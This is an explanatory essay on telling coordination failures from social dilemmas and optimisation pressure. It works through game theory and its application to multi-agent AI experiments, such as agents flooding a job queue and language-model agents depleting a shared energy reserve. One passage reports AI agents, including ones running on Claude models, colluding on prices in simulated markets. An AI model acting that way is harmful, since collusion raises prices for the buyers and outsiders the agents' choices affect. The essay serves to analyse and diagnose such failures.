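# Are collective harms from individually rational choices coordination failures or a product of optimisation pressure?

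## What the two labels mean

A collective harm is an outcome of several actors' choices that leaves a group worse off than another available outcome would. The group may be the actors themselves, as when fishing crews empty their own waters, or outsiders who had no say. Such a harm does not require foolish or malicious actors. Each may be making an individually rational choice, the one that best serves its own aim given what it can expect the others to do.

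Groups of AI agents can produce harms like this too. In one run of an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents with no other means of coordinating flooded a shared job queue with 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. One could call this a coordination failure, because more jobs would presumably have gone through if the agents had settled on a slower pace. One could also blame optimisation pressure, because any agent that pushes hard enough to get its own jobs accepted will flood a queue, regardless of which other agents share it. Researchers use both terms loosely, sometimes for the same event, and the difference is easiest to see in two very small games.

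### Two small games

In game theory, a payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one actor, judged by that actor's own aims. It need not be money, and the aims need not be selfish. An actor's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others choose. The actors' choices form an equilibrium when each is a best reply to the rest, so no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one actor better off and none worse off. Many Pareto improvements can still be possible at an equilibrium, because the definition only rules out gains from one actor changing its choice alone.

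In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), with hunter A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B hunts the stag, A gets 4 by hunting it too and 3 by hunting a hare. If B hunts a hare, A gets nothing by hunting the stag and 3 by hunting a hare. A's best reply is therefore to match B's choice, and the same holds for B. This gives the game two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. Moving together from hares to the stag would raise each hunter's payoff from 3 to 4.

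The hunters chase hares because each doubts that the other will hunt stag. Hunting stag is worth 4 to A if B does the same and nothing otherwise, while a hare is worth 3 for certain, so A should hunt stag only if the chance that B will is above three quarters. If each hunter puts that chance at one half, both will sensibly chase hares.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two accomplices in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent. The usual letters for the payoffs are T (the temptation to defect alone), R (the reward for cooperating together), P (the punishment for defecting together) and S (the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone), and the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

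| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The same payoffs apply to B, so each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, where each gets 1, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. Trust does not help, because even if A were certain that B would cooperate, A would still gain 2 by defecting. Game theorists call a situation like this, in which acting on self-interest leaves everyone worse off than cooperating would, a social dilemma.

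The job queue could be either game, because Anthropic does not report what an agent would have gained or lost by slowing down alone. If an agent gets more of its jobs through by slowing down when the others do, then restraint is a best reply to restraint, and the agents lack only confidence in one another. If an agent that keeps flooding the queue while the others slow down takes most of the slots, then every agent has a reason to flood, even when all the others hold back.

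### Coordination failure, narrow and broad

The narrow sense of "coordination failure" comes from economics. In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, Cooper and John (1988) looked for what various models of underemployment had in common. They set up an abstract game in which each actor chooses a level of effort, and picked out two features. The first is spillovers, in which one actor's effort changes the others' payoffs. The second is strategic complementarity, in which an actor's best level of effort rises when the others put in more effort.

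Let V(e, ē) be an actor's payoff from effort e when everyone else puts in ē. Positive spillovers mean that V rises with ē. Strategic complementarity means that the return to an actor's own extra effort rises with ē, or ∂²V/∂e∂ē > 0. A symmetric equilibrium is a level of effort that is a best reply to itself. There can be several such levels only if the best reply rises with the others' effort, and at some point rises at least one for one. If spillovers are positive throughout, all the actors prefer the equilibria with more effort, but an economy can stay at a low one because no single actor gains by raising effort alone.

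One of their examples comes from the economist John Bryant. Each person's consumption depends on the lowest effort anyone puts in. Nobody gains by working harder than the others, which is tiring and produces nothing extra, or by working less, which lowers their own consumption. Every shared level of effort up to some ceiling is therefore an equilibrium, and everyone prefers the higher ones.

Cooper and John also show that in their general model even the best equilibrium falls short of what the actors could reach by all doing more, because nobody counts the benefit to others. They attribute that loss to spillovers. They describe coordination failures in terms of "multiple, Pareto-ranked equilibria", which is the stag hunt's problem. Economists still use the term this way. In *Coordinating business cycles*, for example, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2025) base a theory of recessions and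 recoveries on firms that want to match one another's production and so face several equilibria.

The narrow sense can reasonably include one more case, in which the actors miss every equilibrium because their choices do not match. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) produced an example with two GPT-3.5 models controlling cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works if both drivers follow it. The mixed pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

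Writing on AI risk often uses "coordination failure" more broadly, for any outcome that all the actors could have improved on by acting together. For instance, *Institutional AI*, a governance proposal from January 2026, describes miscoordination as "locally rational policies generating globally harmful outcomes", which covers both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Hammond and colleagues, by contrast, use "miscoordination" only for agents that share a goal.

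*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the broad sense to describe an experiment in which four copies of a language model drew on a shared energy reserve that renewed itself. Each had instructions to keep its own electricity supply going, and they could not communicate. Once total demand exceeded the reserve's maximum refill rate, the agents ran it down and damaged their own later supply. The paper calls this a coordination failure because the agents' separate choices produced a harm they could have avoided.

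Their benchmark calculations complicate the label, however, because users who cared only about themselves would have sustained the reserve if they discounted the future mildly (by a factor of 0.95). On that calculation, short-sightedness explains the depletion, rather than a clash between self-interest and the common good. They also say that the agents behave like "impatient optimisers", which brings in the other label, optimisation pressure.

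Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) match races to build more capable systems to the prisoner's dilemma, and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, in *GT-HarmBench*, a set of test scenarios for AI models. But they also call the prisoner's dilemma a coordination problem in passing.

They also found some evidence that the games are hard to tell apart from a description alone. When they had a language model match 604 AI risks involving several actors to six basic games, each risk fitted about three games on average, partly because they wanted the matching to be inclusive. But when they wrote scenarios that laid out what each side stood to gain and lose, two human readers working separately agreed on the game in 26 of 30 cases, so the distinction is usable once somebody has worked out the payoffs.

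The prisoner's dilemma is a coordination failure by the broad definition, because both players would gain by switching together, but not by the narrow one. The players' choices match, and there is no better equilibrium for them to miss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists object to using the prisoner's dilemma as a model of cooperation problems at all, arguing that such a problem has no solution if cooperation is not an equilibrium.

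### Optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is a sustained push to make behaviour score higher on some measure, such as profit, jobs completed or a score in training. The push does harm when the measure diverges from what people care about. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal well enough in ordinary use stops tracking it when the push is hard enough. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can predict at what point this will happen in general-purpose AI.

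One of the three possible sources of the push is the actors' own search. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a model that searches a large space of options and selects among them by some criterion. That criterion then becomes a kind of objective, whatever the designers intended.

Training is another source of optimisation pressure. A developer specifies a score, and the training process adjusts the model step by step so that its behaviour scores higher, whether or not the trained model does any searching of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) deals with models that do. The training process and the trained model are then both optimisers, and the model may pursue an objective that differs from the score it was trained on.

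Selection acts on a whole population. Actors or designs that score higher survive, grow or spread, as when users drop one AI agent for another that performs better. This is usually called selection pressure, though Hammond and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include training. Separating selection from training helps anyone who wants to intervene, because a developer controls its own training runs but not which products customers keep. Hammond and colleagues also distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing adapts. For example, two rivals with fixed strategies may compete fiercely for years without any selection taking place.

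The pseudonymous forum writer mesaoptimizer warns against confusing "optimization pressure", an informal idea, with the process of updating a model in training, and admits to having made the mistake dozens of times. The term can also be applied too broadly. Any rational choice involves some search for a better option, so a reader could see optimisation behind both of the games above. The label explains something only when its user can identify the measure and what is pushing behaviour towards it.

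The two labels are not mutually exclusive. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists coordination failure as one of five ways in which optimisation by several agents can go wrong, so it treats coordination failure as a type of optimisation failure. In one of the paper's models, agents spend money to capture shares of a fixed resource and need the rest of their money to use it. Suppose that two agents have 10 units each and receive shares in proportion to their bids. Each gets half the resource whether both bid 1 or both bid 5, but the higher bids leave each agent with only 5 units to use it, instead of 9.

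Selection can also push a group into a coordination failure in the narrow sense. Suppose hunters in a large population meet in random pairs and tend to copy whoever eats best. If 60 percent of them hunt stag, a stag hunter averages 2.4 and a hare hunter 3, so stag hunting dies out. If 80 percent hunt stag, a stag hunter averages 3.2, so stag hunting spreads. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors do better whatever the starting point, because a cooperator averages 3p and a defector 1 + 4p when a share p of the population cooperates. Predicting where the copying leads therefore requires knowing the payoffs as well as the selection pressure.

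The choice of label might affect forecasts. Agents that fail to match their choices should do better as they learn to communicate and predict one another, while agents that optimise a bad measure may do more damage as they improve. The label might also affect remedies. In a stag hunt, a believable announcement can move two hunters from hares to the stag, but a prisoner's dilemma calls for different payoffs, and a harmful optimisation process calls for a different measure or weaker optimisation. The label might affect responsibility as well, since a failure to coordinate spreads the blame across the whole group, while somebody often chose the measure or training run.

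The first diagnostic question is whether the harm is collective, unintended and the result of rational choices. The second is whether a better outcome would last once the actors reached it, and the third is what measure, if any, their behaviour optimises. The last two are whether the harm would return with different actors in the same roles and whether it would shrink if the actors became more capable.

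## Checking that the harm is collective, unintended and the result of rational choices

Both labels apply only when somebody is worse off than they could have been, nobody intended that, and each actor's choice served that actor's own aim. Many harms that look collective fail one of these checks, and it takes less work to find that out before arguing over the label.

### Who is worse off

To tell whether an outcome is a collective harm, we compare it with the other outcomes open to the group, which may differ from what each actor hoped for. Suppose that 100 fishing crews can each work longer hours. Doing so raises a crew's payoff by 5, but the extra catch thins the stock and lowers every crew's payoff, including its own, by 0.03. A crew that did this alone would come out 4.97 ahead, but if all 100 do it, each comes out only 2 ahead. That is disappointing, but it isn't a collective harm, because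 every crew would be at 0 if they all held back.

If the cost is 0.1 instead, each crew expects to gain 4.9 but ends up 5 worse off than it began. There is now a collective harm to the crews themselves. Jon Elster's *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007) separates these two patterns. Its example of the milder one is commuting by car, which may still be better than a poor bus service after congestion has reduced the gain. The traffic could still be a collective harm if some other arrangement would suit all the commuters better.

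Often the actors benefit and other people are harmed. Suppose the price of a hog, in dollars, is 120 minus the number of hogs on sale, in thousands. Raising q thousand hogs costs the farmers q²/2 thousand dollars in total, so each additional hog costs more than the last. Competing farmers expand until the next hog costs as much as it sells for, which happens at 60,000 hogs and a price of $60, giving them a total profit of $1.8 million. If they agree to raise only 40,000 hogs, buyers pay $80 per hog and the farmers' profit rises to $2.4 million.

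The buyers lose $1 million from this agreement, counting both the higher price and the hogs they no longer buy. The cartel solved the farmers' problem, which was competition among themselves. Elster describes firms in this position as facing a prisoner's dilemma, since each would gain by breaking the agreement and selling more at the high price. The buyers are harmed because the farmers succeeded in coordinating, and advising the farmers to coordinate better would only help them hold the cartel together.

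"Coordination failure" fits this case only if the group includes the buyers. They lose $400,000 more than the farmers gain, so in principle they could pay the farmers $800,000 to go back to 60,000 hogs, and both sides would be better off. Anyone who uses the label this way should say so, because the farmers could end the harm but the buyers suffer it. The same caution applies to AI agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments in which language models reached collusive outcomes in simulated markets without explicit instructions, and agents running on Anthropic's Claude models have also colluded on prices.

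In some cases, the actors neither gain nor lose. Elster gives the example of two ice cream sellers on a beach, whose customers go to the nearer stall. Each seller gains by moving closer to the other, until both stand in the middle. On a beach 1,000 metres long, the average customer then walks 250 metres, compared with 125 metres if the stalls stood at the quarter points. The sellers split the customers evenly in both cases, so they have no reason of their own to prefer the quarter points.

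The result changes if customers refuse to walk far. Suppose nobody will walk more than 250 metres each way. If the seller at the 750-metre mark moves to 700, they gain the customers on 25 metres of beach and lose those on 50. Both sellers now do best to stay at the quarter points, because the customers' interest in a short walk affects the sellers' income.

### Whether anyone foresaw the harm

A harm is unintended if nobody was aiming for it. The hog cartel fails this check too, because the farmers wanted the price rise that hurts the buyers, and sabotage also fails it. When somebody wanted the harm, the useful questions are who did it and how to stop them.

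People can foresee a harm without intending it, as most drivers do with exhaust fumes. Elster avoids ambiguity by reserving "unintended consequences" for effects that the actor did not foresee. Asking about intention and foresight separately is simpler, since information can help only if people do not already foresee the harm.

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that writers in many fields had been discussing the same problem under different names. He looked for the conditions that lead people to act without anticipating the results. *"Counterfinality" in Sociological Theories of Action* (Latypov, 2024) lists ignorance, error, the pull of an immediate interest, and public predictions among these conditions. For example, polls that predict an easy win for a party can lead so many of its supporters to stay at home that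 it loses.

Merton's conditions apply to a person acting alone as well as to a group. In *Logic and Society* (1978), Elster concentrated on groups and used Jean-Paul Sartre's term "counterfinality" for what happens when each actor relies on an assumption about the others that could be true for any one actor but not for all of them at once. Latypov lists three limits that Elster put on the term. The unwanted result must replace the intended one, not just accompany it. It must fall mainly on the participants. It must also come from the combination of their actions, each of which would have been correct by itself, so a plan that would have failed for a single actor is a mistake about means rather than a case of counterfinality.

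Elster contrasted counterfinality with "suboptimality", in which every actor expects the others to reason the same way, foresees the bad result and still has no better move. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. *Elster, Marx and Methodology* (1989) describes this as the difference between "parametric" actors, who treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed, and "strategic" actors, who do not.

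Counterfinality can arise among hog farmers without any cartel. Farmers must decide a year ahead how many hogs to raise, and in Elster's example they all assume that this year's price will continue. If the price in the market above is $70, they plan for $70 and together raise 70,000 hogs, and the price drops to $50. They then plan for $50 and raise 50,000, and the price returns to $70, so their assumption is wrong every year. Their combined profit averages $1.65 million a year, compared with the $1.8 million they would make at a steady price of $60.

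The error disappears if each farmer realises that the others are also reacting to the price. If they all expect $60, they raise 60,000 hogs, which produces the price they expected. Elster calls this sort of error the "younger sibling" syndrome, because people tend to assume that others are less able to calculate than they are themselves.

Better information would not change what the fishing crews do. In the version where each crew's longer hours lower every crew's payoff by 0.1, a crew will work longer whether it expects the others to hold back or knows that they won't. If the other 99 crews work longer hours, a crew ends up at −9.9 by holding back and −5 by joining in. Elster says that in overfishing and similar cases, people behave the same way even when they foresee the consequences.

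So correcting a false belief can prevent the harm only if it also changes the actor's best choice, as it does for the hog farmers. This is easy to miss because crews go out fishing whether they fail to foresee the collective result or expect it and see no better option. Elster himself argued that counterfinality and suboptimality often look identical in overt behaviour. *Elster, Marx and Methodology* objects that he cannot then ignore how the actors see their situation, since his classification depends on it. The objection seems right for diagnosis, which requires finding out what the actors believed and then working out what they would have done had they known better.

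Some false beliefs also survive experience. Elster imagines a stag hunt in which each person wrongly thinks that the others are playing a prisoner's dilemma and will defect whatever happens. Each therefore defects, which seems to confirm what the others believed. He suggests that some cultures of corruption may work like this, with people who would willingly pay their taxes if others did. Telling them that tax evasion is harmful would achieve little, because they already know that and need to learn what the others want.

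### Whether the choices were rational

Whether a choice is rational depends on the actor's aims, including how much the actor cares about later results. The energy experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues is useful for this check because they calculated what self-interested users of the reserve would do and compared it with what language models did.

Each run had four copies of one model: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each copy managed the supply of a "prosumer", a customer that both produces and uses electricity. By day it had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare, which it could store in its own battery or give to the shared reserve. By night it needed 10 kWh, which normally left 2.75 kWh to request from the reserve, or 11 kWh across the four copies. It could also switch off up to 3 kWh of its night-time use. If the reserve ran short, the copies had to buy expensive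 power from the grid.

The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full, the level at which it refilled fastest. In the main series, the researchers varied only the refill speed, so the reserve could regain at most 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh in a round. They ran each model ten times at each setting. Each run lasted 24 rounds, but the researchers didn't tell the agents this.

The agents could not communicate, trade or see what the others had taken. Each was instructed to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted, and warned that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity for everyone. They were not told to cooperate or to protect the reserve.

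Conserving the reserve would have required a small cut in use. Even at the slowest setting, normal demand exceeded the maximum refill by only 1.83 kWh, so each agent needed to switch off about 0.46 kWh a night. Once the reserve is empty, each agent has to find the whole 2.75 kWh elsewhere or do without it.

The "reserve gap" in the table is the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a share of that level. It is 0 if the reserve never ends a night below half full and 1 if it is always empty.

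| | Refill up to 13.75 kWh | Refill up to 11 kWh | Refill up to 10 kWh | Refill up to 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Calculated: self-interested users, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Calculated: self-interested users, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
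| Calculated: one planner for all four, either factor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the slowest setting, the reserve became practically empty in 29 of 30 runs, and the agents made at least 93 percent of their grid purchases in the second half of the run.

The last three rows come from two calculations. In the first, a planner picks a single policy for all four users to get the best combined service. The second assumes each user cares only about its own service and searches for policies from which no user gains by switching alone. The discount factor sets how much future service counts. At 0.95, service twelve rounds ahead counts 54 percent as much as service now, and at 0.90 it counts 28 percent as much.

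The models' gaps are about what self-interested users would produce with factors between 0.90 and 0.92, hence the comparison to impatient optimisers.

Whether that makes their choices irrational depends on how long they expected to need the reserve. A discount factor can also represent the chance that the run continues for another round, in which case 0.95 corresponds to an expected 20 rounds and 0.90 to an expected 10. An agent that expected about ten more rounds could rationally have helped to drain the reserve, but if the calculation is right, one that took its instructions to cover a long run could not. The calculation may be wrong because the search covered only policies that stay the same from round to round, and it accepted a result once it found no switch that gained a user more than about 5 percent.

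But impatience alone does not empty the reserve. A planner with a discount factor of 0.90 still conserves it at every setting in the table, because the planner counts the harm each withdrawal does to the other three users. If the agents cared that little about later rounds, they were in a social dilemma, and "coordination failure" describes the result in the broad sense. If they were patient, self-interest already favoured conserving the reserve, so the depletion had some other cause.

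The narrow sense of "coordination failure" would fit patient agents if draining the reserve were a second equilibrium, because each might then drain it only because it expected the others to. The paper reports one approximate equilibrium for each setting and does not establish whether there are more. The ban on communication does not settle the matter either. Agents that cannot talk or watch one another have no way to agree on a limit, so the experiment cannot show that they would have failed to agree if they could. However, the users in the paper's calculations could not talk either, and the patient ones did not need to.

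A simpler explanation is that the agents misunderstood the reserve. Their instructions said that more energy flows in when the reserve has room and none when it is full. But once the reserve is below half full, the inflow shrinks as it empties. At the slowest setting, the reserve regains 9.2 kWh a round when it holds 30, 6.9 when it holds 15, 2.8 when it holds 5 and nothing when it is empty. The agents saw the expected inflow for the current round but had no record of earlier rounds to compare it with. An agent could reasonably have concluded from the instructions that drawing the reserve down would make it refill faster. A sole user of the reserve could make the same mistake, so by Elster's third limit this would not be counterfinality.

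Two further results suggest that impatience does not fully explain the models' gaps. The first comes from a test in which the reserve refilled quickly but faced higher demand, 16.2 kWh a round. The models' gaps there were between 0.63 and 0.72, far worse than the 0.19 of the impatient users they were supposed to resemble, who were self-interested and had a factor of 0.90. The second is that Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102 when the researchers had the models reason for longer at the slowest setting of the main series. Longer reasoning should not make an agent care more about the future, but it might well help it plan. GPT and Grok did not improve significantly, so this second result applies to only one model.

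Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve renews, and a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. Their title nevertheless mentions only the failure to coordinate. That label is accurate in the paper's broad sense of the term, but misleading if a reader concludes that the agents needed a way to reach agreement.

Further runs could distinguish between the explanations. If one agent managed all four supplies and still drained the reserve, the cause could not lie in the relations between agents. If an accurate description of the refilling were enough to keep the reserve from being drained, the likely cause would be misunderstanding. Letting the agents exchange messages would show whether communication helps, but that run would be hard to interpret without the other two because a message could also correct a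 misunderstanding.

### A short checklist

| Question | If the answer is no | The commonest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Are the actors themselves worse off than they could have been? | If outsiders bear the harm, closer coordination among the actors may make it worse. If no better outcome was available to anyone, there is no collective harm. | Saying that "everyone" lost without listing who gained |
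| Did the harm come about without anyone aiming for it? | Look for the party that wanted it. | Treating a harm as unforeseen because nobody wanted it |
| Would the actors have made the same choices if they had seen the harm coming? | Tell them about it, and about how the others are likely to react. | Taking surprise or regret as proof that information would have helped |
| Did each choice serve the actor's own aim over the whole period it cared about? | Look for misunderstanding, poor planning or short-sightedness before changing anyone's incentives. | Calling a choice rational because it paid off at the time |

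## Testing whether a better outcome would hold once reached

Once a harm has passed those checks, we can ask whether the better outcome would last if the actors reached it. If nobody would then gain by being the only one to leave, the better outcome is an equilibrium that the group has missed, which is a coordination failure in the narrow sense. If somebody would gain, the outcome won't last by itself, and the group faces a social dilemma.

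### Running the test

Most of the work comes before that question, in listing the actors and their options, estimating what each actor gets from each combination of choices, and finding the equilibria. Anthropic's flooded job queue is an example, used here with invented numbers. Suppose ten agents share the queue, each can flood it or send requests slowly, and each tries to get as many of its own jobs accepted as possible. The table gives one agent's accepted jobs per hour.

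| | This agent sends slowly | This agent floods |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine send slowly | 30 | unknown |
| The other nine flood | 2 | 12 |

Flooding by all ten agents is an equilibrium, because an agent that slowed down alone would drop from 12 jobs to 2. They would all prefer to send slowly and get 30 each. Whether that would last depends on the missing number, which is how many jobs an agent would get if it alone flooded. If it would jam the queue for itself as well and get 20, it does better to stay slow, so the agents have a coordination failure. If it would crowd out the others and get 80, it will flood, so they have a social dilemma.

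A developer could measure the missing number by capping the request rate of nine agents, leaving the tenth free to flood the queue, and counting how many of the tenth agent's jobs are accepted. The damage alone doesn't distinguish the two versions, because in both, ten agents flood the queue and get 12 jobs each. Finding every equilibrium would take more runs, with some of the nine flooding and some not. The search is easier in games with a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as an actor's payoff when only that actor changes its choice.

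The test has to cover every actor, because one tempted actor can undo the better outcome. If nine agents would stay slow but the tenth has urgent jobs and would flood, only the tenth agent's incentives need to change.

A harm can also be part coordination failure and part dilemma, as in Cooper and John's general model, where even the best equilibrium falls short of what the actors could reach together. Suppose two teams get 1 each if both make a low effort, 3 each if both make a medium effort and 4 each if both make a high effort. When both are at low or both at medium, neither gains by changing its effort alone, but a team that drops from high to medium while the other stays at high gets 5. Teams stuck at low effort could move to medium together and stay there, so their loss from getting 1 instead of 3 is a coordination failure. Getting 3 instead of 4 is the dilemma, because high effort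 would not last without a change in the payoffs.

### Norms for coordination and norms for dilemmas

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit made an early version of this distinction in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977). She argued that certain kinds of social norm are possible solutions to problems that certain kinds of situation create. She separated prisoner's dilemmas from coordination problems and from situations of inequality, in which norms protect those who are already better off.

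*Where Do Norms Come From?* (Sunstein, 2016), a review of the book, gives paying income tax and keeping a promise as examples of the dilemma. People in it cannot easily reach the better outcome without "a norm, backed by appropriate sanctions", and Ullmann-Margalit thought such norms mattered more when the group was large and its membership uncertain. Coordination norms are simpler because the parties want nearly the same thing. Friends who want to meet in New York need to know where, and if the norm is to meet at Grand Central Station, none of them wants to go anywhere else once the others are going there.

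However, the presence of social pressure does not show which of the two kinds a case is. Ullmann-Margalit held that coordination norms also come with social pressure, and that it "slightly" changes the payoffs. Sunstein replies that strong pressure could change them a lot. An outcome may therefore be stable only because people punish those who leave it, so the test is worth repeating without the punishment.

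Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, objected that norms solve neither cooperation dilemmas nor coordination problems. If two people care only about themselves, promising to cooperate does not help, because they face the same dilemma over keeping the promise. A norm that makes them care about honour changes their motives, so they no longer face the dilemma. Likewise, a law that requires driving on the right removes the choice of side. According to Piper, people solve a coordination problem when something lets them predict one another's actions. If a phone call drops and one caller has arthritic hands, both can work out that the one without arthritis will ring back.

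Piper's objection was to the claim that norms emerge from these situations, but it is also useful for diagnosis. The two callers needed only a shared clue because neither could gain by ignoring it, whereas no clue is enough in the dilemma unless the motives or payoffs change.

Ullmann-Margalit also pointed out that it sometimes makes sense for the law to keep people in a prisoner's dilemma, as antitrust law does. The hog farmers' cartel is such a case, since buyers need it to collapse. The stability test shows whether an outcome would last but doesn't settle whether it should.

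### A clean case of miscoordination

The driving experiment that Hammond and colleagues report is easier to classify than the job queue. The two cars, one trained to pull right and the other to pull left, were on a two-lane road with the emergency vehicle behind them. A GPT-4 Vision model described the scene in words, and each car's model then chose a move, such as changing to the right lane or keeping its speed. The researchers counted a failure whenever the two moves conflicted and blocked the emergency vehicle.

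The two drivers failed to let the vehicle through in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for base models without the extra training, even though both drivers wanted to let it pass. If both pull right, neither gains by pulling left alone, and the same holds if both pull left. Both outcomes are therefore good equilibria, but the pair usually reached neither.

Hammond and colleagues note that agents with the same preferences can coordinate if one announces its move and the others follow, since none has a reason to lie or to ignore the announcement. But two drivers with an ambulance behind them may have no time to announce anything, and these two had no earlier encounters to learn from.

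The researchers call the experiment simple and warn that it may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control. The comparison with base models also doesn't show how much of the increase came from the conflicting rules and how much from other effects of the extra training. Two models trained on the same country's rules would make a better comparison.

Their definitions sort failures by the agents' goals, so they do not always agree with the stability test. A failure is "miscoordination" when the agents have essentially identical preferences over outcomes, and "conflict" when their goals differ and they miss an outcome that would be better for all. The drivers count as miscoordinating on either approach. The stag hunters do not have identical preferences, since each would rather be the one with the hare than the one left waiting for a stag. Read strictly, the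 definitions classify their failure as conflict, along with the prisoner's dilemma, even though joint cooperation would last in the stag hunt but not in a single prisoner's dilemma.

### Repeating the dilemma

The best argument for using one broad label is that few real dilemmas happen only once. Actors who will meet again can punish a betrayal, which can make cooperation an equilibrium.

Take the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and suppose that after each round there is a chance δ of another, which works like the discount factor in the energy experiment. Suppose also that B cooperates until betrayed and then defects for ever. If A always cooperates, it gets 3 a round, which comes to 3/(1 − δ) on average. If A defects from the start, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

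3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

For other payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). At δ = 0.75, the game lasts four rounds on average. If each player either cooperates until betrayed or always defects, their average totals are as follows.

| | B cooperates until betrayed | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates until betrayed | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| A always defects | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

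Each player now does best by matching the other, and both prefer mutual cooperation, so the game is a stag hunt. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) does a similar calculation with different payoffs. He traces the idea to David Hume and to Thomas Hobbes's reply to the "Foole", who thinks it can be reasonable to break a covenant. On this reading, the Foole reasons correctly about the wrong game, because he ignores how his conduct now will harm him later.

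The argument that most dilemmas are really stag hunts supports comparing ways of behaving over the whole relationship instead of single moves. It does not support dropping dilemmas as a separate category. The narrow sense of "coordination failure" already fits cases where repetition makes cooperation stable. Where it does not, the actors are still in a dilemma, and calling their problem a coordination failure hides the fact that somebody would gain by defecting. Skyrms also says that repetition turns the problem of cooperation into the stag hunt's problem without solving it, and that problem can itself be hard.

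### How much trust cooperation needs

At δ = 0.75, A gains 4 by cooperating if B cooperates until betrayed (12 instead of 8) and loses 1 if B always defects (3 instead of 4). A therefore does at least as well on average by cooperating if the chance that B will cooperate is at least one fifth. The possible loss is 1 at any δ, because A loses only in the first round, but the possible gain depends heavily on how long the relationship is likely to last.

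| Chance of another round (δ) | Gain if the other cooperates | Loss if the other defects | Chance of cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 16 | 1 | 0.06 |

Game theorists call a choice risk dominant if it is the best reply to someone who is equally likely to make either choice. Hunting hares is risk dominant in the earlier stag hunt, where hunting the stag made sense only if the other hunter was more than 75 percent likely to join in. In the repeated dilemma, cooperation becomes risk dominant at δ = 0.6. When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation passes the stability test, but a player with no idea what the other will do should defect.

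Kagel and Schley (2013), in *How economic rewards affect cooperation reconsidered*, had 114 people play this game for money at δ = 0.75, with a new partner each time a game ended. To test whether the size of the numbers mattered, they showed about half the players payoffs multiplied by 100 but worth the same amount of money. In the first round of each game, people cooperated 65.4 percent of the time with the small numbers and 57.8 percent with the large ones, a difference that was not significant.

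If 60 percent of partners cooperate until betrayed and the rest always defect, cooperating earns an average of 8.4 points and defecting earns 6.4. On that assumption, the many players who opened by defecting would have earned more money on average by cooperating.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 people and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. The table shows the percentage of people who cooperated in the first round, by how many games they had begun.

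| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

Experienced players cooperated about three times as often when cooperation could last, but around half of them still defected. Risk dominance didn't guarantee cooperation either. Cooperation was risk dominant in two of the games with δ = 0.875, yet by the seventh time people played, 86 percent cooperated at the start of the first game and only about a third at the start of the second. By Dal Bó and Fréchette's formula, cooperating was the better choice in the first game if the other player was at least 5 percent likely to cooperate, and in the second if the other player was at least 35 percent likely to. They found high rates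 of cooperation only where cooperating was the better choice even if the other player was very unlikely to cooperate.

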